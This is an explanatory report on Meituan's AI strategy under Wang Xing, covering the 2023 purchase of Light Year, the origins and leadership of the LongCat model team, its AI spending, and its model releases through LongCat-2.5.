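# Meituan's AI strategy under Wang Xing and the origins of the LongCat team

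## How Meituan began building language models in 2023

Meituan is China's largest food-delivery company. Wang Xing founded it in 2010 as a group-discount site modeled on Groupon, according to labindex's directory entry *Meituan*. It added food delivery in 2013 and now also sells hotel rooms, restaurant vouchers, groceries and medicines. Meituan's *2023 Annual Report* lists 21.9 billion deliveries for the year, about 60 million a day, and revenue of RMB 276.7 billion. In 2024, revenue reached RMB 337.6 billion, 770 million people bought something through Meituan, and 14.5 million merchants sold there, according to *Wang Xing*, cls.cn's account of the company's March 2025 earnings call. Wang Xing is chairman and chief executive. His shares carry ten votes each, which gave him 44.33% of the votes on most matters in March 2024. His fellow director Mu Rongjun held another 7.25%, so together they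 had a majority and could commit Meituan to a long and expensive project without the other shareholders' support.

Building a large language model (LLM) is such a project. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most companies that want to use one send requests to a developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the amount of text that goes in and out. A company that trains its own must first train a base model, a general model that it later adapts for its products, and this stage uses most of the chips. For LongCat-2.0, which Meituan released in June 2026, it took more than 50,000 chips over a month, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. A company with its own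 model can adapt it as it likes, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price.

LongCat (龙猫 in Chinese) is the name of both Meituan's family of models and the team that builds them. On 1 September 2025, Meituan released the first public LongCat model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, for anyone to download, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). By November 2026 the series had reached LongCat-2.5, and the models still mainly served Meituan's own business, according to Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026).

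Meituan had been working on language models for more than two years by the time of that first release. On 25 May 2023, half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Wang Xing told investors that Meituan was developing its own base model and applications for it but had nothing to show yet, according to TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023). The work was therefore under way before Meituan bought an AI start-up five weeks later, though that purchase is easily mistaken for the beginning of LongCat.

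### Light Year

The start-up was Light Year (光年之外), founded by Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan. He and Wang Xing, who are not related, were university classmates, and Wang Huiwen was for years the second most senior person at Meituan, as the consultancy Momentum Works noted in its commentary on the deal. He gave up his management post in 2020 but kept a seat on the board.

In February 2023 Wang Huiwen announced on social media that he would put US$50 million of his own money into an "OpenAI for China" for 25% of the shares, which valued the company at US$200 million before it had a product. He also used the posts to recruit staff. His company, Light Year, soon took control of OneFlow, a small Beijing firm whose engineers had built a deep-learning framework (the software in which researchers define and train neural networks), bringing the combined staff to about 70.

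In March, Wang Xing said that he would join the start-up's first large funding round and become a director, according to *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023). KrASIA, which translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, confirms that he did both, and puts the round at US$230 million, raised within two months. He invested US$5 million through an investment company called Qimai, for 0.43% of the shares. HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, invested US$28 million. Neil Shen, who controls the HongShan fund, also sat on Meituan's board. When Wang Xing spoke to investors in late May, Meituan was building a base model, and he was also a shareholder and director of the start-up, which was building its own.

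On 25 June, Meituan announced that Wang Huiwen was resigning from all his positions there for health reasons. The company had to remove his re-election from the agenda of a shareholders' meeting due five days later (Meituan, 2023). On 29 June, Meituan agreed to buy all of Light Year.

### What Meituan paid, and for what

Meituan set out the terms in a stock-exchange filing, *Connected Transactions* (2023). Light Year consisted of a Cayman Islands company, which had taken the foreign investors' money, and a Beijing company, which owned 46.52% of OneFlow. The Beijing company had also borrowed from investors by selling convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares.

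| Who received the money | In exchange for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen's holding company | 76.72% of the Cayman company | nothing |
| Qimai (Wang Xing) | 0.43% of the Cayman company | US$5,000,000 |
| HongShan (Neil Shen) | 2.44% of the Cayman company | US$28,000,000 |
| Other investors | 20.41% of the Cayman company | US$200,673,600 |
| Wang Huiwen | all of the Beijing company | RMB 1 |
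| Bondholders | repayment of their loans | RMB 366,924,000 |

The dollar payments add up to US$233.7 million. The debt was worth another US$50.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, about RMB 7.27 to the dollar. The total is about US$284 million, or the RMB 2.065 billion reported in Chinese headlines. Qimai and HongShan got back exactly what they had paid in May, and TechNode (2023) described the whole cash payment as a refund of the recent financing.

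Light Year held a "net cash position" of US$285,035,563, and Momentum Works concluded that the price matched the cash almost exactly. The arithmetic is right, but net cash ordinarily means cash minus debt, and Meituan did not state in the filing whether it had subtracted the bonds.

If the US$285 million in cash did not already exclude the money owed on the bonds, Meituan gave up about US$284 million, including the debt, and received US$285 million in cash. It therefore acquired the team, its code and the stake in OneFlow at effectively no net cost. If the bonds had already been subtracted, Meituan paid the shareholders US$234 million for a company with US$285 million left after its debts, a net cash gain of about US$51 million.

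There is evidence for each reading. Meituan stated that it had set the total price, including debt, "with reference to" the cash position. The two numbers are within a million dollars of each other, which would be an odd coincidence if one of them left out the bonds. But the book values in the same filing support the other reading. They are US$283.6 million for the Cayman company and RMB 348 million (about US$48 million) for the Beijing company, excluding OneFlow. Their sum minus the bonds is about US$281 million, which is also close to the stated figure. It is unknown how much of those book values was cash, or whether the two companies owed each other money. The match with the total price seems to be the better evidence, though it isn't conclusive.

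The RMB 367 million is also the maximum Meituan had to provide for the bondholders, because the contract only required it to top up the Beijing company's existing funds.

On either reading, Meituan paid nothing for the people or the technology. HongShan's investment a month earlier, US$28 million for 2.44% of the Cayman company, implies a value of about US$1.15 billion for the whole company if every share was worth the same. On that basis, the 76.72% stake that Wang Huiwen gave up for nothing was worth about US$880 million on paper. TMTPost put OneFlow's market value at around RMB 500 million, so another buyer might have paid something even for the minority stake in it.

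Light Year had lost its founder, and the sale took four days. Its investors got their money back, and Meituan got about 70 engineers and other staff. The terms reflected an orderly refund rather than a judgment of the team's ability. Wang Xing and Shen had both invested in Light Year, and both abstained when Meituan's board voted. The remaining directors called the terms fair, and the deal was too small to need a vote of independent shareholders. Meituan said it bought the company to gain leading technology and talent. Li (2023), writing in TMTPost, called the deal both a bailout and a clever purchase, and Momentum Works thought Wang Xing was partly helping an old friend.

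### GN06 and LongCat

Those staff joined a unit known internally as GN06, which makes stand-alone AI applications and does not train LongCat. Its main early product was Wow, a companion app released in November 2023 in which users design characters and talk to them. It later released a web browser, Tabbit. Wang Huiwen recovered and returned to Meituan during 2024, first as an adviser and then as head of GN06. A person close to Meituan told 36Kr, as KrASIA relayed, that the unit reported directly to him and worked outside the company's existing large-model and AI teams. Meituan therefore had other model teams by late 2024.

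The team that became LongCat developed within Meituan's computing and intelligence platform department. A June 2026 Reuters report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, dates its founding to 2023. The careers of two of its senior people fit that date. Pei Peng joined Meituan in 2023 to run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the department's base-model team, and later took charge of LongCat's base models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团方面否认LongCat模型负责人裴鹏离职传言* (2026), a short news item on Meituan's denial of a rumour that he was leaving. He had previously been at Microsoft and Google, where he worked on search, according to 申妈的朋友圈's *美团LongCat团队基础模型负责人裴鹏即将离职* (2026), the post that started the rumour. Wang Jingang, another research lead since 2023, came to LongCat from Meituan's own language technology work, including its database of shops and dishes and methods for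 shrinking models, according to his profile in Tech Buzz China's *WANG Jingang (王金刚)* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Beijing Daily.

There is no positive evidence that anything passed from Light Year to LongCat. No published account of LongCat's origins mentions a former Light Year employee on the team or Light Year code in the models. Wang Xing had announced the in-house base model before Meituan bought Light Year. At the time of the purchase, Meituan said it would support the start-up's own continuing research on large models, which suggests that the two efforts were separate. Yuan Jinhui, the founder of OneFlow and the person most closely tied to its framework, was starting another company by August 2023, with Wang Huiwen as an adviser and investor.

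Still, the sources document the separation between the organisations better than the separation between their staff. A base-model team short of engineers would have had good reason to hire from a group that knew how to build training software, and the press would probably never have reported a few internal transfers. The sources on Pei and Wang Jingang give only the year, so it is unclear who was in place before the end of June. Meituan probably started LongCat independently of Light Year, but it is unclear whether the team later borrowed from Light Year.

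### Two years without a public model

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to choose between scarce American chips and weaker domestic ones. LongCat's engineers began adapting their software to Chinese-made chips in 2023, on a cluster of about a thousand, according to 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*, an article for the newspaper National Business Daily.

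Most of the difficulty came from missing software. A neural network runs as a long series of standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and each operation needs a small program written for the specific chip. Most of these programs already exist for Nvidia's chips, but Meituan's engineers had to write or rewrite many of them for the Chinese chips. They also had to check that the results were accurate enough for training, where small numerical errors can build up over weeks. The Chinese chips had less memory than Nvidia's and moved data in and out of it more slowly. The engineers also had to make thousands of chips exchange their results quickly and keep a training run going when some failed. 数智前线 reported that Meituan became one of the largest internet-industry customers for Ascend, Huawei's AI chips.

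All of this comes from accounts published around the launch of LongCat-2.0 in mid-2026, when Meituan had good reason to stress how long it had been building models. Several of them give the 2023 date, including 王's *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. But they may all rely on what Meituan told reporters, so the repetition adds little support. The accounts also leave a gap between the thousand chips of 2023 and the 50,000 of 2026, and they don't make clear which chips trained the models that Meituan's staff were using in 2024.

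On the March 2025 earnings call, Wang Xing gave figures showing that staff were using such models. LongCat accounted for 10% of the company's use of language models through APIs at the beginning of 2024 and 68% by March 2025. The rest was of other developers' models, which Meituan had connected to the same internal systems so that its product teams could choose among them. Dolphin Research's *Meituan (Minutes)* (2025) describes tools for coding, meetings and documents that combined LongCat with outside models.

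About eight months after Wang Xing had nothing to show, Meituan's own developers were using its LongCat model for one request in ten. That share later rose to roughly two in three, with outside models handling the rest.

Outside models' share of Meituan's language model use fell from 90% at the start of 2024 to 32% in March 2025, but Wang Xing gave no total. If total use grew more than about 2.8 times over those fourteen months, Meituan was sending more requests to outside models at the end than at the start. Such growth is quite possible, since the company was putting AI into customer service and office work at the time. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If it measures requests, a one-line reply to a customer counts as much as an hour-long coding task, and a single high-volume service can change the figure a lot. Meituan had built its customer-service agent on its own model,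 and such an agent answers many short questions.

The figure is also weak evidence of quality. Product teams may have switched because LongCat had improved, because it was cheaper, because it kept company data in-house, or because managers told them to. An outside test would distinguish between these explanations, but outsiders had no LongCat model to download until September 2025.

Meituan also invested in other developers. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, announced in October 2023 that it had raised more than RMB 2.5 billion that year, and named Meituan among its backers. In February 2024 the Chinese press listed Meituan, with Alibaba and HongShan, among the investors in a round of more than US$1 billion for Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Meituan's contribution to either total is not public. KrASIA counted both companies among China's six leading model start-ups in late 2024. Meituan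 stood to gain if either company pulled ahead while its own team, which had a tenth of the internal traffic at the start of 2024, was still catching up.

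## What Wang Xing has said about AI and what Meituan has spent

Wang Xing first set out Meituan's AI strategy on 21 March 2025, on the earnings call for the fourth quarter and full year of 2024. GuruFocus' *Q4 2024 Meituan Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) confirms the date and quarter, though some reports place his remarks on the first-quarter 2025 call two months later. An analyst had asked how Meituan judged the risk that AI would change how people reach its services. If customers ask a chatbot for dinner instead of opening the Meituan app, the chatbot's owner can influence which restaurant and delivery company get the order.

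Wang spent more than 13 minutes on AI, according to cls.cn, and called the strategy offensive rather than defensive. KrASIA's *Meituan's next act* (2025) quotes him explaining that when a technology changes this much, "the only meaningful strategy is to not try defending the old ways". An offensive strategy here means rebuilding Meituan's own products and working methods around AI before a competitor makes them obsolete. It does not commit the company to outspending other developers or selling its models.

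He divided the work into three layers, according to Dolphin Research's minutes of the call. AI at work means tools for Meituan's staff of more than 400,000, such as coding assistants, which by then were writing about 27% of the company's new code. AI in products covers upgrades to what Meituan already offers merchants and consumers, and new "AI-native" products designed around a model from the start. Building an LLM means continuing to train LongCat. Wang said that getting enough graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run such models, had been a top priority for the past year, and that capital expenditure on them would rise in 2025.

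Reports differ on how much Meituan had already spent on GPUs. The English version of the cls.cn article gives "billions of dollars", but it is a machine translation from Chinese. 扬帆出海, a Chinese business site that reposted Wallstreetcn's report, quotes Wang as saying 数十亿元, or several billion yuan. Baptista, covering the call for Reuters, quoted only the word "billions". Meituan's management speaks English on these calls, so the yuan may also have been added in translation.

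Still, the currency is much more likely to be yuan. Two billion dollars was more than RMB 14 billion at the time. All of Meituan's property, plant and equipment, from servers to shared bikes, had a book value of RMB 30.2 billion at the end of 2024, according to Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). If the currency were dollars, GPUs would have made up nearly half of that.

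### From offence to lower capital expenditure

By the next annual call, on 26 March 2026, Meituan had been in a food delivery price war with Alibaba and JD.com for most of a year. Wang still spoke of going on the offensive in AI. "AI is going to revolutionize everything," he said, according to Zhang's *Meituan Founder Vows AI Offensive After China’s Delivery Price War*, published by the business news service Yicai. But he added that Meituan would not "rush to try to become one of the token factories".

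A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. Wang uses "token factory" to mean a company whose business is selling model output by volume. Such a company needs enough chips to serve anyone who will pay and competes with every other seller on price. Meituan's models also produce tokens, but mainly for its own staff, merchants and customers, and the company makes its money from orders, deliveries and advertising. Wang named no company, but KrASIA's *Meituan’s overseas push steadies investors despite second consecutive loss* describes the remark as an allusion to Alibaba, which had just set up a business group called Alibaba Token Hub.

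He also explained why Meituan should train a model even though it didn't want to sell one. According to Futu's *美團2025Q4及全年業績直播* (2026), an AI-generated transcript of the call, he argued that Meituan needs its own model to understand the physical world precisely from its own data, including shops' locations, customer reviews and live information from merchants. He described the model as "catching up with" open-source models. A year earlier he had said that LongCat's test results were comparable to those of China's top models.

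Three months later, at the shareholder meeting on 26 June 2026, one shareholder said that many others feared large AI investments would hurt the core business. Wang replied that the shift to AI was not optional, but that Meituan would not make "reckless investments beyond our financial capacity", as translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of Meituan annual shareholder meeting* (2026). The company was still deciding how much computing capacity to build and how much AI usage to buy from outside providers, and was doing both for the moment. Wang also conceded that AI in Meituan's products had not yet produced "the most explosive results".

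On the call of 28 August 2026, an analyst asked whether Meituan could make money from LongCat-2.0 beyond using it internally. Wang repeated that Meituan would not compete to be a token factory and said its models and AI products were meant to strengthen its core businesses. He listed the same three layers, now called pillars, and said AI was "less about competing on the models" for Meituan (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company would judge its AI strategy by return on investment (ROI), meaning what the spending earns or saves compared with what it costs. Wang was describing priorities "at this stage" and did not rule out selling access to LongCat later.

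Wang made his most specific statement about AI spending on 27 November 2026. He said that Meituan's AI-related capital expenditure orders in 2026 had locked in some computing capacity for future use, so he expected this spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026. The Chinese wording is in *美团王兴：预计明年AI相关的资本支出将低于今年*, a news item from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体). 快科技's *微信AI要接上美团的商家和配送* (2026) adds that AI spending would have to fit the company's overall financial plan, and that Wang expected savings from AI to offset its extra costs gradually over the medium to long term. The reports give no amount for either year.

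No public statement by Wang on AI risk or safety has turned up. The closest is his March 2025 comment, quoted by KrASIA, that "we're both excited and scared" by what was happening. He seems to have been talking about the upheaval for companies like his.

### One policy, or a narrower one

Offence can be compatible with lower capital expenditure, which is money spent on lasting assets, in this case mainly chips and servers. A company can buy several years' worth of these at once, then spread the cost over the years it uses them, as depreciation.

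Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meituan buys RMB 10 billion of servers in 2026 and RMB 6 billion in 2027, and writes off each purchase evenly over five years. Capital expenditure falls by 40%, but the yearly charge against profit from these servers rises from RMB 2 billion to RMB 3.2 billion. At constant prices, the two purchases together give Meituan 60% more computing capacity at the end of 2027 than the first gave it a year earlier. Meituan could therefore do more AI work in 2027 even as its capital expenditure fell. It could also spend more on salaries or outside models, neither of which counts as capital expenditure.

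The token-factory remark is also consistent with offence. In March 2025 Wang was talking about Meituan's products and how its staff work, and none of the three layers was a business selling model output. A year later he called for offence and rejected the token factory in the same answer. On this reading, Meituan's policy has always been to train a model good enough for its own services, put it into those services quickly, and leave the general market to companies with data centres to fill.

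There is also a good case that the policy narrowed because the price war used up the money. Wang first promised higher GPU spending after a very good 2024, when Meituan earned a profit of RMB 35.8 billion and its operations brought in RMB 57.1 billion in cash. In 2025 it lost RMB 23.4 billion, and its operations used up RMB 13.8 billion. Momentum Works' *Meituan founder explains the decision to go to Brazil* reported that Wang had pledged on the first-quarter 2025 call to "take all necessary measures to win this war". The cost appears in the 2025 accounts, where selling and marketing expenses rose by RMB 39 billion, to RMB 102.9 billion, while research and development (R&D) expenses rose by RMB 4.9 billion.

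Even so, Meituan held RMB 166.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, almost the same as a year earlier, though its borrowings and notes had risen by about RMB 24.5 billion over the year. Its shares nearly halved in the year to March 2026. Chief financial officer Chen Shaohui told the June meeting that Meituan had paused share buybacks after May 2025 because of the heavy spending. He put the whole industry's spending on the price war at roughly RMB 200 billion. He also said that Meituan would consider selling some of its stakes in listed technology companies, depending partly on its short-term need for funds. Under those conditions, a chief executive might well promise shareholders to keep AI spending within the company's means, whatever he had hoped for a year earlier.

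The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. R&D spending kept growing through the worst of the price war, and in the fourth quarter of 2025 it was 29.7% higher than a year earlier. Wang announced the lower capital expenditure only after the pressure had eased and Meituan had returned to profit, earning RMB 2.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In 金融界's *美团三季度扭亏为盈，研发开支同比增11.3%主要因AI投入增加* (2026), he calls that quarter a turning point for food delivery, with customers spending more per order and subsidies becoming more rational. If the price war alone had limited AI spending, one would expect cuts in 2025 and a looser budget in 2027. But Chen had warned in August that subsidies were still well above their 2024 level and would take several quarters to come down, and Meituan may stay cautious for a while after its recent loss of RMB 23.4 billion.

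R&D spending growth had slowed by then. In the third quarter of 2026, R&D spending rose 11.3% from a year earlier while revenue rose 21.6%, so R&D fell from 7.3% of revenue to 6.7%.

Wang's purpose seems to have stayed the same, since there is no sign that he ever wanted Meituan to depend on selling models for its income. His financial commitments became narrower. In March 2025 he promised more spending, but from June 2026 onwards he attached a limit or a test of returns whenever he discussed the AI budget. The price war is a likely cause of that caution. It is a less certain cause of the expected fall in spending in 2027, which Wang attributed to the capacity already secured. Annual figures for AI capital expenditure would help settle the matter, but Meituan does not publish them.

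### The largest AI investor without a cloud business?

In March 2026 Wang also said that, leaving aside cloud companies, Meituan had probably invested more in AI than any other Chinese company. Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they can spread the cost of chips over many customers, while Meituan has to pay for its chips mainly from what it earns in local services. Wang added that the investment had no obvious effect on the balance sheet or cash flow, which is believable when compared with a RMB 39 billion rise in marketing costs.

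The most direct figure for Meituan's AI spending comes from Wang Puzhong, who runs its main division, Core Local Commerce. He has said that the company spends more than RMB 10 billion a year on AI and that GPUs and other hardware are an important part of it, according to *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The article does not say when he gave the figure or what else it includes. The table lists the article's budgets for the largest Chinese internet companies alongside Meituan's own figures and the three-year plan that Baptista reported for Alibaba.

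| Company | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | over RMB 10 billion a year | not dated | AI, including hardware |
| Meituan | RMB 26.0 billion | 2025 | all R&D |
| Meituan | RMB 22.4 billion | January to September 2026 | all R&D |
| Tencent | over RMB 200 billion | January to September 2026 | all R&D and capital expenditure |
| Alibaba | over RMB 200 billion | January to September 2026 | all R&D and capital expenditure |
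| Alibaba | at least RMB 380 billion | three years, announced February 2025 | cloud computing and AI infrastructure |
| ByteDance | RMB 200 billion | 2026 | AI infrastructure budget |

Meituan's R&D total is a poor measure of its AI spending. It includes the pay of engineers who don't work on language models, such as those who maintain the app. Meituan attributed the 2025 increase to AI and higher staff costs, without saying how much was due to each. The total also excludes some AI spending. When Meituan buys a server, the purchase price goes onto the balance sheet, and only the yearly depreciation can show up in R&D. If the server is used to answer customers' questions, that depreciation may be counted as a cost of running the service instead. Wang Puzhong's RMB 10 billion therefore can't simply be treated as part of the RMB 26 billion or added to it.

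Meituan's accounts allow a rough check on its AI hardware spending. Its property, plant and equipment grew by RMB 8.5 billion in 2025, after RMB 9.9 billion of depreciation, so it must have added something like RMB 18 billion of new assets. That figure includes equipment for the whole company and ignores anything Meituan sold or wrote off during the year. AI hardware costing several billion yuan, or even RMB 10 billion, would fit easily within it, but a budget on ByteDance's scale would not.

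ByteDance planned to spend about twenty times Wang Puzhong's figure on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Alibaba's three-year plan works out at around RMB 127 billion a year. Meituan spends far less than these companies, but that doesn't contradict Wang Xing's claim, which is much easier to meet because he excluded companies that sell cloud services, as all three of the larger companies do.

A proper test of Wang's claim would compare Meituan with other large companies that put AI mainly into their own products. 虎嗅网 names Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, as one that has taken a similar path. Wang made no such comparison on the call, and he didn't define AI investment. The result could depend on whether that term includes autonomous vehicles, drones, or stakes in other companies. In June 2026, Meituan owned about 3.9% of the model developer Zhipu and 7.6% of the robot maker Unitree,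 and part of the value of such stakes comes from rising share prices rather than from money Meituan spent. Wang's claim is plausible because Meituan puts more than RMB 10 billion a year into AI, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

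## Who runs the LongCat team and where it sits in the company

Meituan builds its models in one part of the company and has a separate department for changing how its main business, Core Local Commerce, uses AI. In June 2026, according to Chinese press reports, the LongCat team and the teams making AI applications reported to Li Shubin, head of the Meituan platform, the unit responsible for the main app. Core Local Commerce created the AI Transformation department that month, and it reports to the division's chief, Wang Puzhong. 凤凰网科技 reported that the department was created on 9 June and named Mu Yao as its head.

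Li had already taken on more of the AI work by late 2025. That November Liu Jiong, the former head of Light Year, began reporting to him, according to KrASIA's *Meituan hires top talent Pan Xin as it doubles down on AI*, which relays reporting by the Chinese outlet Leiphone. GN06, the application unit that absorbed Light Year, was hiring more slowly by then, and Meituan had scaled back stand-alone apps such as Wow. A year later, 虎嗅网 listed two more units alongside LongCat and GN06, one for multimodal innovation (models that handle images, sound or video as well as text) and one for AI products sold to businesses, but did not say who either unit reports to.

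### Building models and applying them

The LongCat team decides what data to train on, how to design the network and how to use a very large cluster of chips for weeks at a time. An application team takes a finished model, which need not be LongCat, connects it to menus, order records or software tools, and checks whether it does a particular job well and cheaply enough. Even in-house tools are not tied to LongCat. Feixiang, a messaging app that Meituan introduced for its own staff around the time it created the AI Transformation department, can connect to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

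The division of labour isn't strict. KrASIA reported that Meituan's financial services, customer service and e-commerce units were all hiring their own AI specialists in late 2025, particularly for post-training, the stage after pretraining. Some model training therefore happens in the business units.

The split lets LongCat's researchers work on general ability without taking orders from every product team. The drawback is that lessons from real use, such as an agent booking the wrong table, have to pass between departments before they can affect the next model. The team's leader seems to know the problem. GeekPark's *国产卡万亿参数模型发布背后，美团的 AI 人才决心* (2026), an article about LongCat's recruiting, quotes the unnamed leader as saying that once work turns into A handing requirements to B, its ceiling has already dropped. The remark was about engineers and researchers inside LongCat, who design the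 software and the models together, but it applies at least as well to LongCat and Core Local Commerce.

Wang Xing has played down competition on models, but the team describes its purpose differently. In July 2026 GeekPark wrote that LongCat's highest goal since 2023 had been to reach the frontier of model capability, and that serving the existing business was not the only reason for building models. Each message suits its audience, since shareholders worry about cost and few top researchers want to join a team that aims only to be good enough. But a general model that competes with the best needs far more computing power than one that only answers merchants' questions, so at some point Meituan will have to favour one aim over the other in its budget.

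According to GeekPark, Meituan formed LongCat from existing senior technical staff and meant to keep it small. The team has no formal performance targets, plays down job grades and doesn't set groups to compete on the same project. Interns can talk directly to its leader. In June 2026 Meituan opened a separate graduate recruitment programme for LongCat, with no fixed upper limit on pay. One graduate became a lead on the pretraining of LongCat-2.0 little more than two years after leaving university. GeekPark's article relies heavily on LongCat's managers and recruiters, so its account of the working culture is partly promotional.

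### Who heads the team

Cai Xunliang heads LongCat, according to a November 2026 report by 虎嗅网, which says his team builds base, multimodal and agent models. Reports in July had seemed to identify Pei Peng as the head. Time Weekly's *美团方面否认LongCat模型负责人离职传言* (2026) calls Pei the head of the LongCat model in its headline and credits him with leading work on language, multimodal and agent models, nearly the same work that 虎嗅网 attributes to Cai's team.

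The evidence suggests that Cai was senior to Pei all along, rather than replacing him as team lead in the summer. LabIndex, a third-party directory and not a strong source, lists Cai as head of AI and LongCat team lead in an entry whose latest news item dates from May 2026, two months before the first reports that Pei was leaving. Those reports also give Pei a narrower title in their text than in the headline. Time Weekly calls him head of base models, and Guancha's *美团龙猫大模型预训练负责人将离职* (2026) corrects that to head of pretraining for the base models. Most likely Cai ran the whole team and Pei ran pretraining, perhaps with wider duties. Neither 虎嗅网 nor LabIndex describes Cai's earlier career.

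Pei graduated from Peking University and worked for Microsoft in China and the United States from 2007 to 2016, before working at Google, according to 申妈的朋友圈. Wang Jingang is the team's technology director. He has a doctorate in engineering, more than 40 papers and more than 20 patents, according to Tech Buzz China.

Gu Qi led the general agents team. 杨 (2026) reports in *传美团LongCat通用Agent团队负责人顾奇将离职创业* that he was also responsible for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a reasoning model, and worked on post-training and on the software for training and running agents. He joined Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group in late 2022 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In late 2024 he was on a ByteDance team building models for code. He studied mathematics at Tsinghua University, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's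 *美團大模型通用Agent負責人將離職*.

Pan Xin joined Meituan in late 2025 from Sharge, where he was chief technology officer and oversaw a smart-glasses project. Before that he was a researcher at Google DeepMind, ran work on Baidu's deep-learning framework and led the development of vision models at ByteDance. Unnamed sources told 36Kr, in a report relayed by KrASIA, that he leads multimodal AI innovation at Meituan and oversees several applications, including the LongCat app. 虎嗅网 lists a multimodal innovation unit, whose name matches his role, separately from Cai's team. If that is his unit, he oversees the LongCat app from outside the team that builds LongCat.

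### Reported departures

On 24 July 2026, 申妈的朋友圈 reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pei was about to leave. Meituan told Time Weekly on 27 July that this was untrue. That evening, Guancha published an exclusive report in which an unnamed source said Pei was leaving and gave his exact title.

Meituan may have been denying the whole story or only a detail, such as his title or the timing. Guancha appears to have had its own source, which makes the report more credible than a single rumour, but the company's denial is the only statement on the record.

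The report about Gu also began with 申妈的朋友圈 and one unnamed source. It came out on 28 August, the day Meituan published its second-quarter results, and said he was leaving to start a multimodal model company and was talking to venture capital firms. 杨 and Hong Kong Economic Journal repeated it without adding a source or a comment from Meituan, so all three publications rely on the same unnamed source. Gu's departure is therefore less well supported than Pei's, though no denial has turned up.

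In a September opinion column, *美团AI，花大钱办小事*, 超聚焦 (2026) added a third name, Su Hui, a senior engineer or researcher on the team. 超聚焦 argued that the three men covered pretraining, post-training and agents, almost the whole process of making a model, and asked whether the team was falling apart from the top. No later confirmation from Meituan or any of the three has turned up.

If all three did leave, LongCat lost a lot of experience within a few months. Meituan still released LongCat-2.5 in November, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the model builds on LongCat-2.0 and much of the work may have been finished before anyone left. The next model trained from scratch will be a better test of how well the team works without them.

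### What the author lists can show

LongCat's technical reports offer some evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. They generally list authors alphabetically and put an asterisk beside people who have since left. The report on LongCat-Image, an image model, also marks the project's leaders.

The citation for the report on LongCat-Video, a video generator, in Meituan's model card lists the team's collective name and then ten people, from Xunliang Cai to Tong Zhang. Cai comes first alphabetically, so his position is not evidence that he runs anything. He is the only one of the five leaders described above to appear. Pei, Wang Jingang and Gu were presumably working on other models, and Pan joined at about the time the report came out. The citation has no asterisks to mark people who left, but citations normally omit such marks, so their absence doesn't show that all ten people stayed.

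Comparing asterisks across reports gives only a rough count of new departures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one report marks 5 authors as departed and a later one marks 12. The later report might include all five earlier leavers or none of them, so it shows between 7 and 12 new departures. It would miss anyone who left before contributing to the later model. Asterisks also don't show a person's rank, reason for leaving or date of departure, and a report can't mark people who leave after its publication. The author lists for models released before July 2026 therefore can't settle what happened to Pei or Gu.

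### Releases and Chinese chips

The team went from its first public model to one nearly three times as large in fourteen months. Caixin Global puts the first, LongCat-Flash-Chat, at 560 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The dates of LongCat-Flash-Thinking and LongCat-Next come from Meituan's technology blog and GMT8 Press' *Meituan open sources original multimodal large model LongCat-Next* (2026). TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) gives the newest model's launch date, and TMTPost's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* gives the date its weights were released.

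| Date | Model | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | LongCat-Flash-Chat | 560 billion parameters; first public LongCat model |
| 22 September 2025 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | step-by-step reasoning and use of software tools |
| October 2025 | LongCat-Video | video generation |
| 27 March 2026 | LongCat-Next | text, images and speech in one model |
| 30 June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion parameters; trained on 50,000 Chinese-made chips; open weights on 6 July |
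| 2 November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | 1.6 trillion parameters; image understanding and longer agent tasks; open weights on 10 November |

The large language models in this series use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into specialised parts and runs only a few of them for each token. LongCat-Flash-Chat uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, and LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 and 56 billion, or about 48 billion on average. LongCat-2.0 has 2.9 times as many parameters in total but does only about 1.8 times as much work per token.

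Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 30 trillion tokens, according to 王. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in total (6 × 48 billion × 30 trillion). If 50,000 chips did this in thirty days, each averaged roughly 67 trillion operations a second. Modern AI chips can perform several hundred trillion at peak, so Meituan's figures for chips, time and data are consistent even if the chips spent much of their time waiting for data.

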